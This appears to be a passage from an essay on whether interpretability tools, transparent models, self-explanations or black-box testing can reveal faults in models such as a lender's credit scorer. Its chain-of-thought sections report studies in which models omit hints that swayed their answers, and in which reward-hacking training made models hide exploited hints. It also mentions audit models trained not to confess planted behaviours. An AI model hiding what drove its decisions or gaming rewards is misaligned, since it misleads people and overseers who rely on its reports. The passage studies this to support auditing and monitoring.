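Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Autoencoders sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. They had also looked promising for finding false cues and badly labelled data, until simpler methods achieved similar results. The researchers recall in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that early gains repeatedly disappeared once they had found a strong method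 to compare with.

One possible reason is that an autoencoder discards some of the information in an activation, so a probe trained on its features cannot use that information. These comparisons also put sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage because a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, while people who favour autoencoders mostly want to find things that nobody has thought to label. That use is tested more closely in AuditBench, where autoencoders helped only occasionally.

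### What a planted fault can and cannot show

Researchers plant faults in models so that they know what a tool should find. With an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether a surprising explanation has revealed a real problem or is wrong, and people tend to accept whatever looks plausible. Planted faults also let researchers compare many tools on the same task. If a tool can't find a strong planted fault, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler one.

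Success is harder to interpret, because the investigator usually knows that a fault exists. Suppose that 5 of 100 credit models have a serious hidden fault, and an auditor finds 4 of them but also wrongly flags 20% of the 95 sound models. Of her 23 reports, 19 would be wrong, yet she would score 80% in a test that included only faulty models. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. The 2022 study of X-rays is more informative in this respect, because it included sound models and measured false alarms.

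Planted faults may also be unusually easy to find. Casper and colleagues point out that trojans tend to be very strong associations, so ordinary debugging may be much harder. Sheshadri and colleagues make the same point about language models, where brief training on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of the network. A fault that developed gradually over all of training might be spread more widely. In other ways, Sheshadri and colleagues' models may be harder to audit than real ones, because they were trained not to confess and most faulty models are not.

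How researchers plant a fault can determine which tool works best. Letting a model continue a raw text worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, with success rates above 80%. This is expected, because such a model can reproduce text similar to its training documents. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles the origin of a real fault, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on several kinds.

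### Where the tools have helped

The evidence best supports using interpretability tools to check a suspicion. If a developer suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag or a background, and has images that contain that feature, a heat map or a concept test can support her suspicion, though she still needs to rule out a false alarm. A linear probe can detect a known kind of request with little compute. Some evidence also suggests that LIME helps people predict the outputs of a model that uses tabular data, and that tools that read a language model's internals can help people decide what to ask it.

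The evidence is much weaker for faults that nobody suspects, which is where developers need help most. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have reported comparatively few real cases in which a tool revealed an unknown fault. One example is the source tag in the horse photographs. The agar under the sugar-beet leaves is a less clear case, because plant specialists were suspicious before anyone looked at a heat map.

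An explanation tool is therefore more useful to the lender's developer if she already has a question. If she has heard about the factory closure, she can check how the model treats low-income applicants who have recently moved and find the combined penalty. If she hasn't, she may see "length of residence" in a chart of important inputs, think of a reason it should matter, and approve the model.

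## Could transparent models, self-explanations or plain testing do the job instead?

If explanation tools often miss the faults that matter most, a lender might do better without them. It could use a model that people can read directly, ask a language model to state its own reasons, or test the model thoroughly without looking inside it.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use transparent models. An explanation that matched a black box's calculations everywhere would be equivalent to the black box, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, the reader can't tell whether her case is in the other 10%.

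An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while relying on inputs that the model doesn't use. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They included race as an input and concluded that COMPAS depended on it. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history in the data.

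Her argument works well against simple models that stand in for complex ones, but it is weaker against narrower statements. An explanation shorter than the model always leaves something out but can still be true. For example, it is true that the woman with 50 points would have been approved with a higher income, even though this omits most of the formula.

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules, which predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

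- he is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

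A program called CORELS found the list by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS found this list in under a minute.

According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that the model is simple enough for people to understand if the company published it. But a simple formula does not help people who are not allowed to see it, so a lender that switched to a transparent model could still end up in a dispute about trade secrets.

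### How much accuracy does a readable model give up?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least for tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Her team gained more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and starting again.

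Two kinds of readable model are common for such data. A scoring system adds up a few points, each for a simple condition such as "more than two late payments". In the version that *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) describes, each condition concerns a single input, so the lender's combined penalty for low income and a recent move would not fit. Generalised additive models, such as Caruana's pneumonia model, are more flexible. They replace the points with a curve for each input,

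f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ),

so that risk might fall steeply with income at first and then level off. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular version, also includes terms for selected pairs of inputs. It could represent the lender's rule exactly.

Several comparisons support Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven additive models against seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found neither type of model consistently better, although neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive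 Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBM ranked ahead of XGBoost, a widely used black box built from decision trees, on a set of regression problems (those that predict a quantity).

The differences can be very small. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) compared models on 24 real datasets using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. LightGBM, another model built from trees, averaged 0.9094 and EBM averaged 0.9080. With a gap of that size, LightGBM would correctly order 14 more out of 10,000 pairs of one defaulter and one reliable borrower.

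*TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, is less favourable to readable models. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. With careful tuning, EBM scored 1,292 and LightGBM 1,532, which implies that LightGBM would beat EBM on about 80% of datasets. Elo doesn't measure the size of those wins, but they were not all tiny. On average, the best method for each dataset had 14.4% less error than EBM and 8.3% less than LightGBM.

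The leading black boxes have also improved since then. Many are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. *TabAbax* (2026) reports TabArena rankings in which one such model, TabPFN-3.5, scores 1,859, while the older TabPFN-2.6 scores 1,577. Rudin's claim that there is often no significant difference predates these models, and researchers need to test it again.

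*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 credit-scoring benchmark of 41 methods in which models that combine many simpler ones gained 3 to 5 AUC points. That is far more than the gap between LightGBM and EBM in Krishnamoorthy's tests, perhaps because lenders' traditional models are simpler than EBM.

A lender can't tell from averages like these which model will work best on its own loan records, but it can fit an additive model and a black box to those records and compare them. This is close to one of Rudin's proposals for regulation, that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate the transparent alternatives were. The lender should try more than one alternative, because Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 transparent methods on 216 datasets and found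 no stable ranking for classification, where the model predicts a category such as "will repay". Methods designed to produce very compact models also took much longer to train.

### What a readable model leaves undone

Transparent models can still be long. Krishnamoorthy counts an average of 2,278 components in EBM, each a value a reader might have to inspect. His method, which limits the number of components, used 14 to 28 times fewer than the tree-based black boxes, and its AUC was within 1.4 points of theirs. A long model is easier to use for one applicant than to audit as a whole, because only one value from each curve applies to her.

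Reading the model removes any doubt about what it computed, but someone still has to decide what to tell her. The CJEU held that handing over a complex formula does not amount to an explanation, and even the lender's short rule would leave many applicants unsure what to do next. Someone has to turn −10A − 20C − 20AB into a statement about her income, her missed payment and her recent move. American lenders also have to choose what to compare an applicant with, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that this choice can change the leading reason in models built from decision trees too.

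Transparent models are mostly unavailable for photographs and text. An additive model needs inputs that mean the same thing in every case. A given pixel might show a horse's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next, so a curve for that pixel would mean nothing. A word's effect also depends on the words around it. Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for example by having them compare a new picture with past cases. People can look at the past cases, but a neural network usually still determines which pictures are similar. No transparent model can write the lender's letters as well as a language model does.

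### Asking a language model for its reasons

A language model can produce an explanation in words without any extra tool. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is easy to read and often useful, but it may leave out factors that affected the answer.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their written reasoning.

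In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea in a test of models trained specifically to reason at length. They inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed account is not necessarily more honest. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for a higher score, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

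Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six types of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. He left one type out of the main analysis because it only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. For the other five types, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

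| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in Anthropic's 2025 test. Much of that increase probably comes from the method, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The model itself may also have changed. A different set of judges put the overall rate at 82.6%. The differences between hints and between models are therefore more informative than any single percentage. Larger models did not reliably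 acknowledge the hints more often.

The final answers mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning did. In a rougher count based on keywords, it appeared in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asked them to select one option, which left little room for reasons. Either way, someone who sees only the answer usually does not learn about the hint.

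A model's written reasoning may not have produced its answer, even when it mentions the right facts. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion to Young's study, cites research that examined models' internal activity and found that some had settled on an answer early but kept writing out reasoning.

### Should a lender send this text to an applicant?

Suppose the lender gives a language model the woman's file, which includes a note from a loan officer who would refuse her. The note tips the model towards refusal, but the model then writes a sensible paragraph that mentions only her low income and missed payment. Both facts are true and are ordinary reasons to refuse a loan, so neither she nor the lender would suspect that the explanation was incomplete. If the lender sent her the paragraph, the lender would not be explaining the procedure "actually applied".

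The note resembles the two hints that models in Young's study mentioned least often, another person's opinion and an earlier answer. Young measured those rates on exam questions, and they may not hold for credit files. They are still a good reason not to treat a model's explanation of its decision as evidence of how it reached that decision.

Sending the full chain of thought would reveal more, but it would often still omit the influence that mattered. It would also be hard to read. The median length in Young's study was between 827 and 3,818 tokens, depending on the model, while the GDPR requires information to be concise and in plain language.

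It is safer to let the language model extract facts and have an ordinary program make the decision. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues that translates a question into a short program and runs it to get the answer. The lender could have a language model read the bank statements and record an income, then apply its three-fact rule. The rule would show exactly how the score was calculated, and an officer could check the recorded income against the statements. Open-ended judgements can't be turned into such a program.

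Developers have more use for the reasoning text than applicants do. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that even incomplete reasoning text can help people monitor a model. If the text mentions the officer's note, the developer has found something to investigate. If it doesn't, she still has to test for the note's influence, for instance by removing the note and rerunning the model.

### The argument for testing alone

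Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, would rely on such tests for nearly everything. He argues that people can decide whether to trust a model without understanding how it works, and his argument has four premises:

1. A trained model is a fixed function. If one also fixes any random numbers it uses, the same input always gives the same output.
2. To trust a model is to expect that it will meet a particular standard, such as being accurate or fair, on particular data.
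3. People can express any such standard as a calculation on the model's outputs.
4. Anyone who can run the model at will can collect evidence about its outputs on any data.

It follows that running the model is enough, without seeing inside it. Shen adds that seeing inside is often not enough, since programmers who can read every line of a complex program still have to run it to find the bugs. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote discusses a similar position in medicine called reliabilism.

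Shen extends the argument to debugging. A bug is an unwanted output, he argues, so a developer can find it by changing inputs and studying errors, and fix it by changing the training data or objective. He accepts that some laws require explanations, such as the American requirement to give reasons for refusing credit. In 2022 he thought the GDPR required little explanation, but the CJEU has since found that it includes a genuine right to one.

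The third premise is the most doubtful. Doshi-Velez and Kim think people need explanations when nobody has written down everything that matters. Shen replies that people should work harder on the definition. This is good advice for a lender that has never decided what it means by fairness, but people often recognise a violation before they can define the standard. Shen concedes this, and also that testing can take enormous effort and that looking inside a model sometimes requires little or no data to reveal a limitation.

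### When one person contests a decision

Test results describe a model's performance over many cases. If the lender told the woman that its model was correct for 90% of applicants, she would still not know whether it was correct for her, or what to dispute.

The lender can also test the model on one person's case. It could run her file again with a higher income, get a score of 80, and tell her so. This only requires running the model, so Shen is right that nobody has to look inside it. But the result is a counterfactual explanation, so his argument doesn't show that the lender can avoid explaining the decision.

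The fourth premise also fails for her, because the lender can run the model at will and she can't. Shen distinguishes people who don't know that a model exists, people who know but have limited use of it, people who can run it freely, and people who can also see inside it. Most loan applicants fall into the first two groups. They depend on the lender to choose the tests and report the results truthfully, unless the law lets them request their own tests.

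### When no test triggers the fault

If a fault affects one application in 10,000, a developer who tests 1,000 random files has a 90% chance of never triggering it. She would need about 30,000 files for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and she would still have to notice that the output was wrong. Random testing gives a useful upper limit on how common a fault can be, but only among applicants like those in the test files.

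Testing can also miss a fault that affects many test files. If 10% of applicants have both a low income and a short time at their address, about 100 of 1,000 files will trigger the combined penalty. But if the developer scores the model against old records that include the factory town, the penalty will look correct because many of those people did default. She needs a reason to doubt the records before she can design a test that exposes the problem.

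Here a transparent model has an advantage over testing, because a loan officer who knows about the factory can see the term −20AB in the lender's formula and object to it, even if nobody has tested it. The experiments with planted faults give little reason to expect that a post hoc explanation of a neural network would reveal such a problem.

Sometimes, though, partly understanding how a model works is enough to suggest the right test. In one of Shen's examples, an analysis of an image classifier shows that it uses spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. A developer who learns this can predict that the classifier will fail on sauce without a spoon, and test that prediction on a few photographs.
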